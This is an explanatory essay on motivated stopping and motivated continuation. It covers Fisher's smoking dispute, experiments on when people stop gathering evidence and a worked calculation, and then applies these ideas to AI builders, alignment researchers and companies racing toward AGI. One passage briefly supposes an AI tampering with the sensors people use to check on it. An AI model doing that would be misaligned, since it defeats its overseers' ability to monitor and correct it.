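# Motivated stopping and motivated continuation in reasoning about AI risk

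## The 2007 essay on when to stop looking for evidence

Motivated stopping means ending a search for evidence or options because the current conclusion is welcome. Motivated continuation means prolonging the search, or suspending judgment, because the current conclusion is unwelcome. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named both in *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, a short essay he posted online on 28 October 2007. He argues that the decision to end a search is itself a judgment, which hidden motives can bias just as they can bias the search.

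Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, and is best known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Even critics such as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call him the "central figure" of the AI safety community in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their attack on a book he had just published with his colleague Nate Soares. Many of his readers gathered around LessWrong, a site he launched in 2009, and began calling themselves rationalists. They study errors of reasoning, including their own, and have long argued about AI risk, by which they mean the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

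Yudkowsky does not mention AI in the 2007 essay. In August 2008 he applied the idea to people with plans for building AI, and LessWrong authors writing about AI risk were still linking to the essay in May and June 2026.

Yudkowsky begins with how psychologists study decisions. Most experimenters give their subjects a set of options and record which one each subject picks. The "fast and frugal" school, which studies the simple rules people use when time and information are short, noticed that outside the laboratory people have to come up with the options themselves. Yudkowsky adds that people also have to gather the evidence, which usually takes time, effort or money. Someone buying a house, for example, sees one house, then another, and compares them. Along the way she revises what she wants, such as how near to work she needs to live and how much she will pay. She picks which house to view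 next, and at some point decides she has seen enough.

Her stopping rule is whatever determines when she has seen enough houses. She should view another if the expected improvement in her choice outweighs the lost Saturday. Decision theorists call that expected improvement the value of information. (The first reader to comment under the essay pointed Yudkowsky to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*, on how a reasoner with limited time should think.) Hardly anyone makes this calculation when buying a house, so she may stop because she loves the kitchen and would rather not hear about problems with the roof, or keep viewing for another year because she does not really want to move.

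The essay builds on a distinction that Yudkowsky takes from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich. People who want a claim to be true ask whether the evidence *allows* them to believe it, while people who want it to be false ask whether the evidence *compels* them to, which is a much stricter test. Suppose the evidence, fairly weighed, makes a claim 65 per cent likely. A reasonable person could lean towards believing it or hold out, so the evidence allows belief without compelling it. The hopeful reader accepts the claim and the reluctant reader declines it, and both can truthfully say they looked at the evidence.

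Gilovich's distinction concerns how people treat the evidence they already have, and Yudkowsky extends it to evidence they have yet to look for. Someone with a hidden motive for choosing the best current option also has a hidden motive to stop and refuse to consider other options. A person who has a hidden motive for rejecting that option has a reason to delay judgment and think up more options, to "find something, anything, to do instead of coming to a conclusion". Both habits are forms of motivated reasoning, the mostly unconscious tendency to reason towards conclusions one wants.

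Motivated continuation is harder to object to than motivated stopping because gathering more evidence looks like a virtue. Yudkowsky sometimes opposes it because evidence is often costly and, worse, slow to gather, and he sees nothing virtuous in refusing to use the evidence one already has. A person who reaches a conclusion today can still change their mind later.

He finds motivated stopping in more places. People stop early when they fear a third alternative to the two they are considering, or when their argument has an obvious counter-argument that they would rather not see. They also stop when acting has already made them feel good. A donor who feels good about having given may prefer not to find out how well the plan worked.

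The essay's practical advice is a pair of warning signs. Yudkowsky tells readers to suspect motivated stopping when they end a search after reaching a comfortable conclusion, even though they could still gather a lot of evidence quickly and easily. They may have websites left to visit or counter-counter-arguments left to consider, or they may not yet have closed their eyes for five minutes by the clock and tried to think of a better option. He tells them to suspect motivated continuation when some evidence leans in a way they do not like and they decide that, before they have to do anything uncomfortable, they need more evidence, which is hard to gather and which they know they cannot get soon. Planning to look something up on Google in the next half hour does not count as motivated continuation.

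Both signs depend on how much time or money it takes to get more evidence. An honest searcher stops when the next piece of evidence would take more time or money than it is worth, so a person who stops while useful evidence is still easy to get must have some other reason. An honest searcher also gathers the quick evidence first, so a person who asks only for the slow kind may want the delay. But these signs justify only suspicion. For some questions, the only evidence that could settle the matter is slow and expensive to get, and a person who says so may be right. Using the signs also requires knowing which conclusion the person would find comfortable, which is hard to know even about oneself.

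Earlier the same month, Yudkowsky had urged readers to hold off on proposing solutions to a problem, whereas this essay tells them to stop delaying and reach a conclusion. He addresses this "apparent contradiction" in a footnote, distinguishing one hour spent discussing a problem, with the mind carefully cleared of all conclusions, from ten years spent waiting for another $20 million study. The discussion is brief and comes before anyone has a conclusion to protect. In the case he has in mind, the much longer and more expensive wait comes after the evidence has started to favor one side.

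### R. A. Fisher and smoking

The essay's main example is R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, who maintained in the 1950s that nobody had established a causal link between smoking and lung cancer. He suggested that a gene might incline some people both to smoke and to develop the disease. Fisher was a smoker and a consultant for tobacco firms, and Yudkowsky suggests that the consulting may have given him a hidden motive to find the existing evidence insufficient and to prefer that the search continue.

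Yudkowsky writes, without giving a source, that Fisher "testified to Congress" that correlation is not causation. Fisher argued in letters to the *British Medical Journal* and *Nature* and in two lectures, which an American quarterly, *The Centennial Review*, printed in 1958. He reprinted these pieces in chronological order in a pamphlet, *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959), and his table of contents lists no testimony. He lived until 1962, and a transcript could conceivably turn up in the records of some hearing, but without one there is no basis for repeating the claim.

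The rest of the example is more accurate, although Fisher's position was more nuanced than the essay suggests. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957), his letters to the *British Medical Journal*, he answered an editorial demand that doctors bring the hazards home to the public "by all the modern devices of publicity". He conceded there was a good case for further investigation, but he objected to the certainty and insisted that nobody thought the matter settled.

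In 1957, according to the history *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a study group with members from the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute concluded that the evidence established smoking as a cause of cancer "beyond a reasonable doubt". In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and several other leading statisticians and epidemiologists answered the critics' objections in detail. They agreed that there was more to learn, but wrote that a doctrine of never assessing what is already known until the last possible piece of evidence arrives would "be a novel one for science". Yudkowsky made nearly the same argument 48 years later.

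Waiting for direct evidence against the gene hypothesis could have taken decades. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, refuting it directly would have required a randomised trial of smoking that ran from youth into old age. The nearest practical substitute was a study of identical twins of whom one smoked and the other did not. Such a study appeared in 1996, 39 years after Fisher's letters, and found more lung cancer in the twins who smoked. Epidemiologists in the 1950s rejected the hypothesis on evidence they already had. Lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, as smoking spread, and a population's genes do not change that fast.

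Fisher did look at trends over time, and drew the opposite lesson. He argued that lung cancer was rising faster among men than among women, though women had recently taken up smoking in large numbers. But lung cancer takes decades to develop, so the recent rise in women's smoking would not yet have shown up in their cancer rates. Stolley (1991), in *When Genius Errs*, a critical review, judged that Fisher got this kind of data "quite wrong" and had made no attempt to put all the evidence together. Fisher called for more research but organised no study to test his own hypothesis. He seems to have settled on a few pieces of evidence that suited him, such as some tables on the smoking habits of twins, and looked no further, which is closer to motivated stopping. A person can combine motivated stopping with motivated continuation by accepting very little evidence for their own view while demanding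 more for their opponents'.

Those who have studied the case disagree with Yudkowsky, and with each other, about why Fisher did it. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022), reports the view of Robert Proctor, a historian of the cigarette industry, that Fisher was naive, unlike the tobacco executives, who had plenty of evidence that their product caused cancer. Gelman adds that Fisher was very conservative and that cigarettes were a conservative cause. Stolley gives a longer list of reasons. Fisher was fond of smoking, disliked criticism of any part of his life, and objected on principle to mass public health campaigns. He thought medical researchers neglected genetics, and he distrusted any study without randomisation. He had also just retired and had little to do, and audiences around the world were ready to hear him on lung cancer. The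 reasons Gelman quotes from Stolley do not include payment, though Gelman himself has no doubt that Fisher took the money.

Yudkowsky therefore needs his "maybe", because he infers a motive from two facts, that Fisher advised tobacco firms and that Fisher held the view those firms wanted. The money may have produced the view, the firms may have sought out an eminent statistician who already held it, or Fisher's politics may have drawn him to both. We can still say with some confidence that Fisher's conduct fits the warning sign, even without knowing his motive. A commenter under Gelman's post goes further in Fisher's defence and points out that doubt was reasonable in the early 1950s, when the first studies were new and had flaws. That defence is fair for 1952 but much less so for 1958, and it doesn't explain why Fisher was so sure of his own alternative.

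### The follow-up of 31 October 2007

Three days after the essay, Yudkowsky applied the idea to his own readers. He had just asked them, in "Torture vs. Dust Specks", whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with more than seven trillion threes in it. Yudkowsky would choose the torture. People still disagree about this. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, published in March 2026, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) sided with him against critics who count his answer against utilitarianism.

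Some readers disputed the question instead of answering it. In the follow-up, "A Case Study of Motivated Continuation", Yudkowsky predicted that their thinking had "trended toward a particular uncomfortable answer" for at least a fraction of a second before they began to find fault with the dilemma. When every visible option is uncomfortable, he advises gritting your teeth and choosing anyway, according to the one-line summary that MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] A Case Study of Motivated Continuation*, passed on when reposting the essay.

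This stretches the concept. The smoking dispute had studies to wait for, but the person who poses a thought experiment stipulates all the facts, so the only way to prolong the search is to keep questioning the question. Also, only the person accused can check the prediction. One reader in the 2011 discussion, Shmi, did check, and reported that Yudkowsky was right about the flinch. After much more thought, Shmi still refused to choose torture, because one ought to be very sure of an argument before torturing someone on the strength of it. That is a serious reason even if a flinch came first. Another reader, commenting on *[SEQ RERUN] Torture vs. Dust Specks*, explained that their moral judgment did not take a number that large as an input, in which case declining to answer was accurate.

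Readers of LessWrong have also applied the warning signs to other people. In the LessWrong discussion *How do you identify motivated cognition in other people?*, one commenter proposed looking for much the same signs as in oneself. The commenter considered opposition to easy tests strong evidence of motivated stopping. Enthusiasm for difficult tests, especially ones that nobody can yet perform, was moderate evidence of motivated continuation, and so was waiting for the result of a specific test before taking a position. By that last criterion, a doctor who reasonably waits for trial results before prescribing a new drug would also show moderate evidence of motivated continuation.

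## How a biased stopping point changes what people conclude

To see how far a motive has moved someone's stopping point, we need to know where an honest searcher would have stopped, which is where the value of information no longer exceeds its cost. For the house buyer in Yudkowsky's essay, the value of one more look is

VOI = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ E[U(a) | s] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here s is a result the look might produce, P(s) is its probability, a is a choice open to her, and U(a) is how well that choice turns out. E stands for the expected value, and max means she takes the best choice available. The formula is how well she can expect to do if she sees the result before choosing, averaged over every possible result, minus how well she can expect to do by choosing now.

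Suppose a buyer has settled on a house and only the roof worries her. She thinks it is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and a wrong guess either way would cost her $5,400. Roofers are right two times in three, independently of each other. Her expected loss is $2,700 if she guesses now and $1,800 if she follows one roofer's opinion, so that opinion is worth $900. If the first roofer says the roof is sound, one more opinion is worth nothing by itself, because even a disagreement would only return her to even odds and give her no reason to change her guess. But two more opinions are worth $400 as a pair, because both might disagree with the first and change her mind. A buyer who thinks only one opinion ahead will therefore stop too early, even without a hidden motive.

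An honest searcher may also demand more evidence for one answer than for the other. If missing a rotten roof would cost far more than an unnecessary repair, a house buyer should require more evidence that the roof is sound than that it is rotten. A buyer who loves the kitchen tends to require less evidence that the roof is sound.

### Experiments on when people stop

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each subject put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, as the psychologist Dan Gilbert explains in a passage quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.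 Subjects who thought an unchanged strip was bad news waited longer before they accepted the result.

This experiment measures stopping directly, but people who feel well have some reason to doubt a bad result, so part of the delay may come from expectation rather than hope. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, addressed this by making the welcome and unwelcome answers equally likely. Their 84 participants played 80 rounds of an online game in which televisions and telephones moved along a conveyor belt. In each round, participants could watch for as long as they liked before judging whether they were in a television factory or a telephone factory. Each factory made its own product 60 per cent of the time and the other product 40 per cent of the time.

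The researchers told each participant that they had "invested" in one type of factory. Participants won points whenever a round took place in a factory of that type and lost points whenever it didn't, whatever they answered. They also won points for correct answers and lost points for incorrect ones, so they had nothing to gain from wishful thinking.

Participants were still wishful, watching fewer items before giving the welcome answer than before giving the unwelcome one. They misjudged 31 per cent of the unwelcome factories and 25 per cent of the welcome ones, and a second study with 92 people showed the same pattern. The effect was not large. Participants gave the welcome answer in about 54 per cent of rounds, compared with about half for an unbiased player.

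To explain the early stopping, Gesiarz and colleagues modelled each judgment as a point that drifts between two boundaries, one for each answer, as evidence comes in. The model fitted best when the point started slightly nearer the boundary for the welcome answer and also drifted more readily towards it. Starting nearer means a person needs less evidence to reach the welcome answer. The researchers took the faster drift as a sign that participants gave welcome evidence more weight than unwelcome evidence, a bias that appeared in 87 per cent of participants. So participants may have stopped early partly because they overestimated how much evidence they had.

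Chen and Heese (2020), in *Fishing for Good News*, ruled out that possibility by displaying the correct probabilities on the screen. Their 496 subjects, in a laboratory in Bonn, each chose between two options without knowing which one would cost a stranger €4. For about half the subjects, one option paid an extra €1.25, and the chance that this option was harmless started at 35 per cent. Before choosing, they could draw balls from a computerised box, which held 60 white balls in 100 if the paying option was harmless and 40 if it was harmful. Draws were free, and a hundred of them took about half a minute.

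In the August 2021 version of the paper, subjects with money at stake stopped at a 25 per cent lower rate than the others when they had drawn more bad news than good, and at a 15 per cent higher rate when they had drawn more good news than bad. A black ball was bad news because it made it less likely that they could take the money with a clear conscience. The pattern was stronger among subjects who scored above the median on a reasoning test, and Chen and Heese found no significant effect among the rest, so confusion is an unlikely explanation. This is the clearest evidence of the three that a motive can change when people stop even if they read every piece of evidence correctly.

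Motivated continuation can also help other people. Most subjects stopped early even when they had no money at stake, and the median across the whole experiment was five balls. Those who wanted the €1.25 kept drawing after bad news, and some of them learned that the paying option was harmful. Chen and Heese estimated that if these subjects had searched like subjects with no money at stake but chosen just as selfishly as they did, 62 per cent of strangers would have escaped the loss, compared with the actual 68 per cent. In the journal version, Chen and Heese (2026) report no evidence that the selfish motive left the strangers worse off overall.

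### Experiments on which evidence people choose

Other well-known experiments measure which evidence people choose and provide little evidence about when they stop looking. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, gave 44 students a questionnaire that classed them as high or low in "emotional lability", meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. The students then had to test a claim about the people in a study, for example that everyone with low lability had died early. They saw four cards, each representing one person in that study, marked "low", "high", "early death" and "late death". The other half of each person's record was on the back, and the students could turn over two cards.

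The right cards are "low" and "late death", because only a person with low lability who died late could refute the claim that people with low lability die early. People usually overlook the "late death" card. Among students whom the claim did not threaten, 10 per cent picked the right pair, against 46 per cent of those for whom it implied their own early death. In a second experiment, 80 students tested stereotypes such as "all women are bad drivers". Among those facing an insulting claim about their own group, 52 per cent answered correctly, against 16 per cent of everyone else. Wanting a claim to be false made these students better at testing it.

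The largest body of evidence concerns what people choose to read. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants. In a typical study, people state an opinion or make a decision, then pick articles from a list, half of which support their position. The average preference for supporting material was 0.36 standard deviations. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* expresses this as an odds ratio of 1.92, or nearly two supporting pieces for every opposing one. Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau it was good news that people sought out opposing views close to one time in three.

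The preference was about twice as strong on questions tied to people's values, such as abortion, as on other questions. It reversed when the opposing material was more useful for a task, such as preparing for a debate. But these studies mostly offered a short list of articles, so they can't show when people would have stopped reading.

People can choose their evidence unconsciously. *Motivation biases behavior but not perception* describes four experiments in which the value people attached to an outcome affected where they looked, which in turn explained differences in what they perceived. Gesiarz and colleagues suspected that participants in their factory game similarly paid more attention to the welcome objects.

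A pleasant conclusion is not always enough to produce bias. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020) studied how more than 1,500 people changed their beliefs after good or bad news on subjects such as cancer survival and infant mortality, and found no tendency to trust the good news more. Thaler deliberately chose news that had no bearing on his participants' self-image or practical interests, whereas the people watching test strips, playing the factory game or drawing balls in Bonn all had something of their own at stake.

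### A worked example

A simple calculation can show how much a biased stopping rule could distort someone's conclusions, which none of these experiments does. Suppose a new technology is either dangerous or safe, with even odds at the start. Evidence arrives as independent signals, each twice as likely to point to the truth as away from it. Each signal therefore either doubles or halves the odds that the technology is dangerous.

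An even-handed searcher stops when the odds reach 8:1 in either direction. A motivated searcher who wants the technology to be safe accepts "safe" at 2:1 but "dangerous" only at 32:1. One signal can be enough for this searcher to conclude "safe", but concluding "dangerous" takes five more signals of danger than of safety.

Mathematicians call this kind of problem gambler's ruin, after a gambler who bets one coin at a time until she either goes broke or reaches a target. We want to know which stopping point the searcher reaches first. Because the odds began even, any run of signals that ends at 2:1 for "safe" is exactly twice as probable in a safe world as in a dangerous one, and so is the total probability of all such runs. Likewise, the runs that end at 32:1 for "dangerous" are 32 times as probable in a dangerous world as in a safe one.

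Let x be the chance that the motivated searcher wrongly concludes "safe" in a dangerous world, and y the chance that she wrongly concludes "dangerous" in a safe world. She is certain to reach one verdict or the other eventually, so the chances in each world add up to 1:

In a dangerous world, x + 32y = 1.

In a safe world, 2x + y = 1.

The equation for the safe world gives y = 1 − 2x. Substituting this into the equation for the dangerous world gives x + 32 − 64x = 1, so 63x = 31. Then x = 31/63, or 49 per cent, and y = 1/63, or less than 2 per cent. The formula for gambler's ruin gives the same result. If r = 1/2 is the ratio of a misleading signal's probability to a correct one's, the chance of reaching "dangerous" in a dangerous world is (1 − r)/(1 − r⁶) = 32/63, which leaves 31/63 for x. The even-handed searcher's chance of error, z, satisfies z + 8z = 1 in either world, so she errs one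 time in nine.

The motivated searcher misses a real danger about half the time, more than four times as often as the even-handed one. Across both worlds, she announces "safe" 74 per cent of the time, although the technology is safe only half the time. That figure also follows from a general rule in an earlier draft of Chen and Heese's paper, *Motivated Information Acquisition*. If a searcher's probability starts at p and she stops at either a lower value l or a higher value h, she reaches h with probability (p − l)/(h − l). Here the probability of danger starts at 1/2 and ends at either 1/3 or 32/33, so she announces "dangerous" with probability 11/42, or 26 per cent.

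Nearly all of the extra error comes from motivated stopping. If the searcher accepts "safe" at 2:1 but "dangerous" at the ordinary 8:1, she still misses a real danger 47 per cent of the time. If she instead accepts "safe" at 8:1 but requires 32:1 for "dangerous", she misses a real danger 12 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the even-handed searcher. But motivated continuation delays her verdict, which takes about twelve signals on average in a dangerous world instead of seven. This delay may matter more than the verdict if people are using the technology in the meantime.

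These thresholds do not by themselves prove a motive, because someone who honestly thought a false alarm was much worse than a missed danger could choose the same ones. Distinguishing motives from prior beliefs is even harder.

### Correct odds, misleading conclusions

When the motivated searcher stops at "safe", the 2:1 odds she gives are correct. Across 63 dangerous worlds and 63 safe ones, she would conclude "safe" in 31 of the dangerous worlds and 62 of the safe ones, so two thirds of her "safe" verdicts would be right. She would conclude "dangerous" in the other 32 dangerous worlds and one safe one, which matches the 32:1 odds she would claim. Her motive changes how often she reaches each verdict, but not how strongly the evidence supports it once she has stopped.

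Statisticians call this optional stopping and have long argued about it. With ordinary significance tests, a researcher who checks the result after every observation and stops as soon as it looks significant will report false positives far more often than the intended 5 per cent. Critics therefore want researchers to fix the stopping rule in advance or correct for it. Many Bayesian statisticians reply that the same data support a hypothesis equally well whatever made the researcher stop.

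Each side is right about a different number. The searcher misses 49 per cent of real dangers, and that figure depends heavily on her stopping rule. Given the signals she saw before saying "safe", the probability of danger is one in three whatever her rule. She also cannot always reach "safe" by choosing when to stop. Even if she never accepted "dangerous", she would reach 2:1 for "safe" in only half of the dangerous worlds and would search forever in the rest.

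So if she said "probably safe, but there is a one in three chance that it isn't" and acted accordingly, stopping early would do limited harm. She would keep the precautions worth having at those odds and go on collecting evidence as long as that took little effort. Stopping early does more harm when she treats 2:1 odds as settling the question, drops the precautions and stops paying attention.

People who hear only her verdict and take her for an even-handed searcher will read "safe" as 8:1 odds of safety. They will put the chance of danger at 11 per cent when it is really 33 per cent. They will also give too little weight to a verdict of "dangerous", which she reaches only at 32:1. Suppose ten such searchers, each with independent evidence, study a technology that is in fact dangerous, and five say "safe" and five "dangerous". An audience that gives every verdict the same weight will see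 a tie. But one "dangerous" and one "safe" together favour danger by 16 to 1, so five such pairs favour it by about a million to one.

The reassuring result about the odds also fails if she chooses slanted evidence and counts it at full value. Suppose she asks only enthusiasts, who call the technology safe nine times in ten when it is safe and eight times in ten when it is dangerous. An answer of "safe" from them should shift her odds toward safety by a factor of only 9:8, but she counts it as 2:1 and stops. If the technology is dangerous, she will still stop at the first answer 80 per cent of the time. Hart and colleagues' participants, who preferred articles that agreed with them, ran this risk if they forgot how they had chosen their reading. An audience can correct for an early stop if she reports every answer she received, but to correct for her choice of enthusiasts it also has to know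 whom she decided not to ask.

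## Charges against AI companies, researchers and sceptics

In the dispute over AI risk, people have to guess where and why their opponents stopped looking for evidence, based on what those opponents say and what they stand to lose. Psychologists, who control everything their subjects see, can watch them stop. Some accusers link to *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, and others make the same kind of charge in their own words.

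### Would-be builders of AI

Yudkowsky linked to his own essay in *Dreams of AI Design*, which he posted in August 2008. He complained that many people who planned to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle the full range of tasks a human mind can, had stopped looking for an explanation of intelligence once they had a name for it, such as "massive parallelism". He illustrated the problem with Aristotle's belief that the brain cools the blood and so makes people more contemplative. A designer who accepted that might try cooling a computer, but could predict what a contemplative computer would do only by imagining a contemplative person. Telling a chess program to make good moves is no better, because a programmer needs something like a search tree, which lays out possible moves and replies and works back from the results.

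Yudkowsky ends by calling this error "early stopping on mysterious answers to mysterious questions". His evidence is that the designs gave nobody a way to predict what the finished machine would do. He says little about motive. He argues that people don't notice how much they have left unexplained because most of the brain's work is hidden from them, so the early stopping he describes is not necessarily motivated.

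The charge has held up only in part. Yudkowsky mocked designers who build a "massively parallel neural net, just like the human brain" and are shocked when nothing much happens. Today's strongest AI systems are very large neural networks, and their builders still can't fully explain how they work. He was right that the explanation was missing, but people got much further without it than he expected.

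A month later Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, brought a similar charge against himself, without using the terms from his essay. In late 2002 he had realised that his 1997 plan for building an AI would have been catastrophic if it had worked at all. He had spent the years in between carefully not changing his mind. One reason he gives is that people in the field respected those who had code, or were at least ready to write some, and he couldn't bear to stop saying he was ready. Above all, he writes, he had not grasped at gut level that a mistake could really kill him.

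Yudkowsky then extends the diagnosis to other AI builders. When someone urged them to work on safety first, they tended to reply that less careful projects would beat them. He suspects that losing the race frightened them, while the prospect of killing everyone by mistake did not feel real. He admits that it is "unsafe to say what other people are thinking", and his main evidence is that he used to say the same thing himself. Although he was recalling this six years later, it is good evidence about his own thinking, but it is weak evidence about anyone else's.

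Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, answered him in a comment under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Legg argued that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected safety to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a project that put safety first would be unlikely to finish first. Another commenter replied that finishing sooner is pointless unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Both arguments can be judged without knowing what frightened Legg. As he predicted, companies have built powerful AI before anyone has worked out how to make it reliably safe, but that doesn't settle whether joining them was wise.

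Yudkowsky concluded that he should have refused to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe". This sounds like the endless waiting he had condemned a year earlier, but here the mistake to be avoided was like stepping on a landmine, which can't be reversed the way most premature decisions can. Information is much more valuable when a mistake is irreversible, so a long search can be reasonable even if the searcher also has a motive for delay.

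### Machine-learning researchers in 2022

In June 2022 Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a post that grew out of a Twitter argument about why people who build AI weren't more worried about it. Michael Page thought that nobody had laid out the case for the risks clearly enough. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, quoted the old line that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it.

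Bensinger disagreed with both of them. He thought there were already plenty of good introductions to the subject, and he called the salary explanation "only a small part of the story". Researchers could discuss AGI far more than they did without coming close to quitting, and many could easily find other good jobs.

His own explanation was closer to embarrassment. Machine-learning researchers wanted their work to sound important, which meant playing AI up, but they also wanted to sound respectable, which meant playing it down. In a post that links to the 2007 essay, he described the field as "motivatedly searching for some third option that doesn't exist". He listed seven popular ways of avoiding the subject:

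- keeping quiet and attending to something else
- arguing about whether "AGI" is the right word
- speaking only vaguely, or about familiar goals such as curing cancer
- putting the large effects off to an indefinite "someday"
- assuming that change will be gradual
- saying that the future is not a scientist's job
- calling any discussion of it irresponsible speculation

Several of these fit motivated continuation well, because they let a researcher put off a conclusion indefinitely without gathering any evidence. But Bensinger denied that the core problem was self-deception or self-serving bias. He thought information was spreading too slowly because people were nervous about saying what they privately believed. A researcher who keeps quiet about an alarming conclusion they have already reached doesn't have a biased stopping rule.

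Bensinger offered his impressions of the field as evidence, and people who had worked in industry partly confirmed them. One recalled that raising AGI safety over lunch at a large company's AI lab was a faux pas. Another said that colleagues found it so hard to make machine learning do anything useful that they couldn't imagine it improving itself, which is a reason based on experience and doesn't require a hidden motive. A third commenter thought the arguments for AI risk weren't very strong. In this commenter's view, they seemed widely accepted in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good, because the people who found them convincing were the ones who stayed to discuss them.

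Much of Bensinger's description is now out of date. In May 2023 many senior researchers and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". MIRI's *The Problem* quotes the statement and expresses discomfort with ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Pay in the field rose over the same period, so the salary explanation does not easily account for the change. Bensinger's explanation fits better, because nervous people can speak up quickly once someone respected has done so. But AI also improved enormously, which gave researchers a straightforward reason to change their minds.

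Some people still keep quiet, but now more because of their employers. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind later advised people on LessWrong to assume that anyone who represents a large company in public "will not be fully speaking their mind". We can therefore infer little from a cautious interview about where the speaker's private search ended.

### Safety researchers

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, made the charge against people who already accept that AI is dangerous. In December 2024 he published *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he called a postmortem. Alignment is the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Wentworth compares most people working on it to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He says they work on easy problems, whether or not solving them would help humanity survive.

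Wentworth offers two explanations, only one of which involves motive. In the first, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a research problem. Alice chooses a hard one, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and leaves for other work. Bob chooses an easier one, produces something tangible and gets more funding. After enough rounds, the field is full of people like Bob, even if nobody has deceived themselves. Wentworth concedes that this process would fill the field with easy problems even if those were the right ones to work on.

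The second explanation is much closer to motivated stopping, although he doesn't cite the 2007 essay. His third newcomer, Carol, is trying to get an AI to reveal what it knows. She notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and briefly wonders whether she could do without reliable sensors. She sees no way to begin and goes back to an easier problem within seconds. Afterwards she finds a reason for going back, for example that the easier work will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the rest.

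Carol's case fits one of Yudkowsky's warning signs almost exactly, since she hasn't spent even five minutes by the clock on the hard question. If she had worked on it for six months and then left, as Alice did, we would have no reason to suspect her. But Carol is invented, and the closest the post comes to an experiment is a workshop where people had to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* at the first attempt. Wentworth reports that participants very reliably added an assumption that simplified the puzzle, then claimed the puzzle was impossible without that assumption. The workshop may show that people do this with puzzles, but it doesn't measure how many alignment researchers do it in their work.

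He also makes the charge hard to answer. He mostly takes it as given that the field is working on the wrong problems, and refers anyone who disagrees to earlier posts. He tells the researchers he is describing "quiet please, the grownups are talking", and apologises for it. He says that a researcher who is argued out of one rationalisation will promptly find another. That may be true of someone who is flinching, but someone with several good reasons would behave the same way.

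One later reviewer found Wentworth's account of flinching insightful but doubted that researchers always have to aim directly at the big problem, since some do great work by following their curiosity. Another replied that much of what Wentworth condemns is sensible prioritisation, because people should work where they can make progress. That reviewer complained of "armchair psychologizing" and said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in a leading training programme, but agreed that AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy. An organiser of a conference that Wentworth had praised called blanket dismissals silly and defended several mainstream lines of research.

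A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* suggested a further cause. MIRI pioneered the kind of theoretical research Wentworth wants, and when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that the whole approach was doomed. Someone who avoids a problem because the best-known specialists gave up on it may be mistaken, but isn't necessarily flinching from it. Wentworth's strongest explanation is the one about Alice and Bob, which doesn't require him to guess anyone's motives.

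### Companies and the race

Wentworth also tells a hypothetical story about "Sam", the head of an AI company, who wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. Sam meets two intelligent advisers. One thinks racing is incompatible with safety, while the other's views might permit it on a generous reading. Sam adopts the second adviser's views and keeps racing. He resembles the searcher who asks only enthusiasts. Sam can honestly say that he consulted an expert, so outsiders would need to know whom else he asked and why he rejected their advice.

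The more common charge is that companies end the search for alternatives by declaring that nobody can stop the race. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes make this charge on behalf of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international treaty to pause advanced AI development. They cite Yudkowsky's essay when discussing politicians, not companies. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears a convincing briefing on AI risk, files it under "interesting, probably true" and returns to the subjects her voters write about. In a footnote, they call this motivated stopping and offer a second explanation, that people suffer more for being wrong alone than for being wrong along with everyone else.

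The real case behind the story is less clear. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, told PauseAI that she agreed with its position but asked for more public support. She may have been looking for an excuse, or accurately describing what she could get other politicians to vote for.

da Rui and Fournes discuss companies separately and without the essay. They say some company leaders believe that the race is inevitable and stay in it because they fear a worse outcome if they leave, whereas others are simply reckless. The belief that a pause is impossible, they argue, is "a major reason no one tries". In reply to the claim that China would never agree, they point out that leading Chinese scientists have repeatedly signed international warnings about catastrophic AI risk. They also mention a reported Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on data centres, which favours the other side. Their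 post is an appeal for money, so they too have an interest in what readers conclude about the chances of a pause.

*AGI in sight* lists arguments for racing, including that policymakers are too clueless to slow AI down and that getting AGI sooner would leave more time to study it. It warns that there is far more interest behind racing than behind slowing down. That is a reason to check these arguments carefully, but it doesn't refute any of them.

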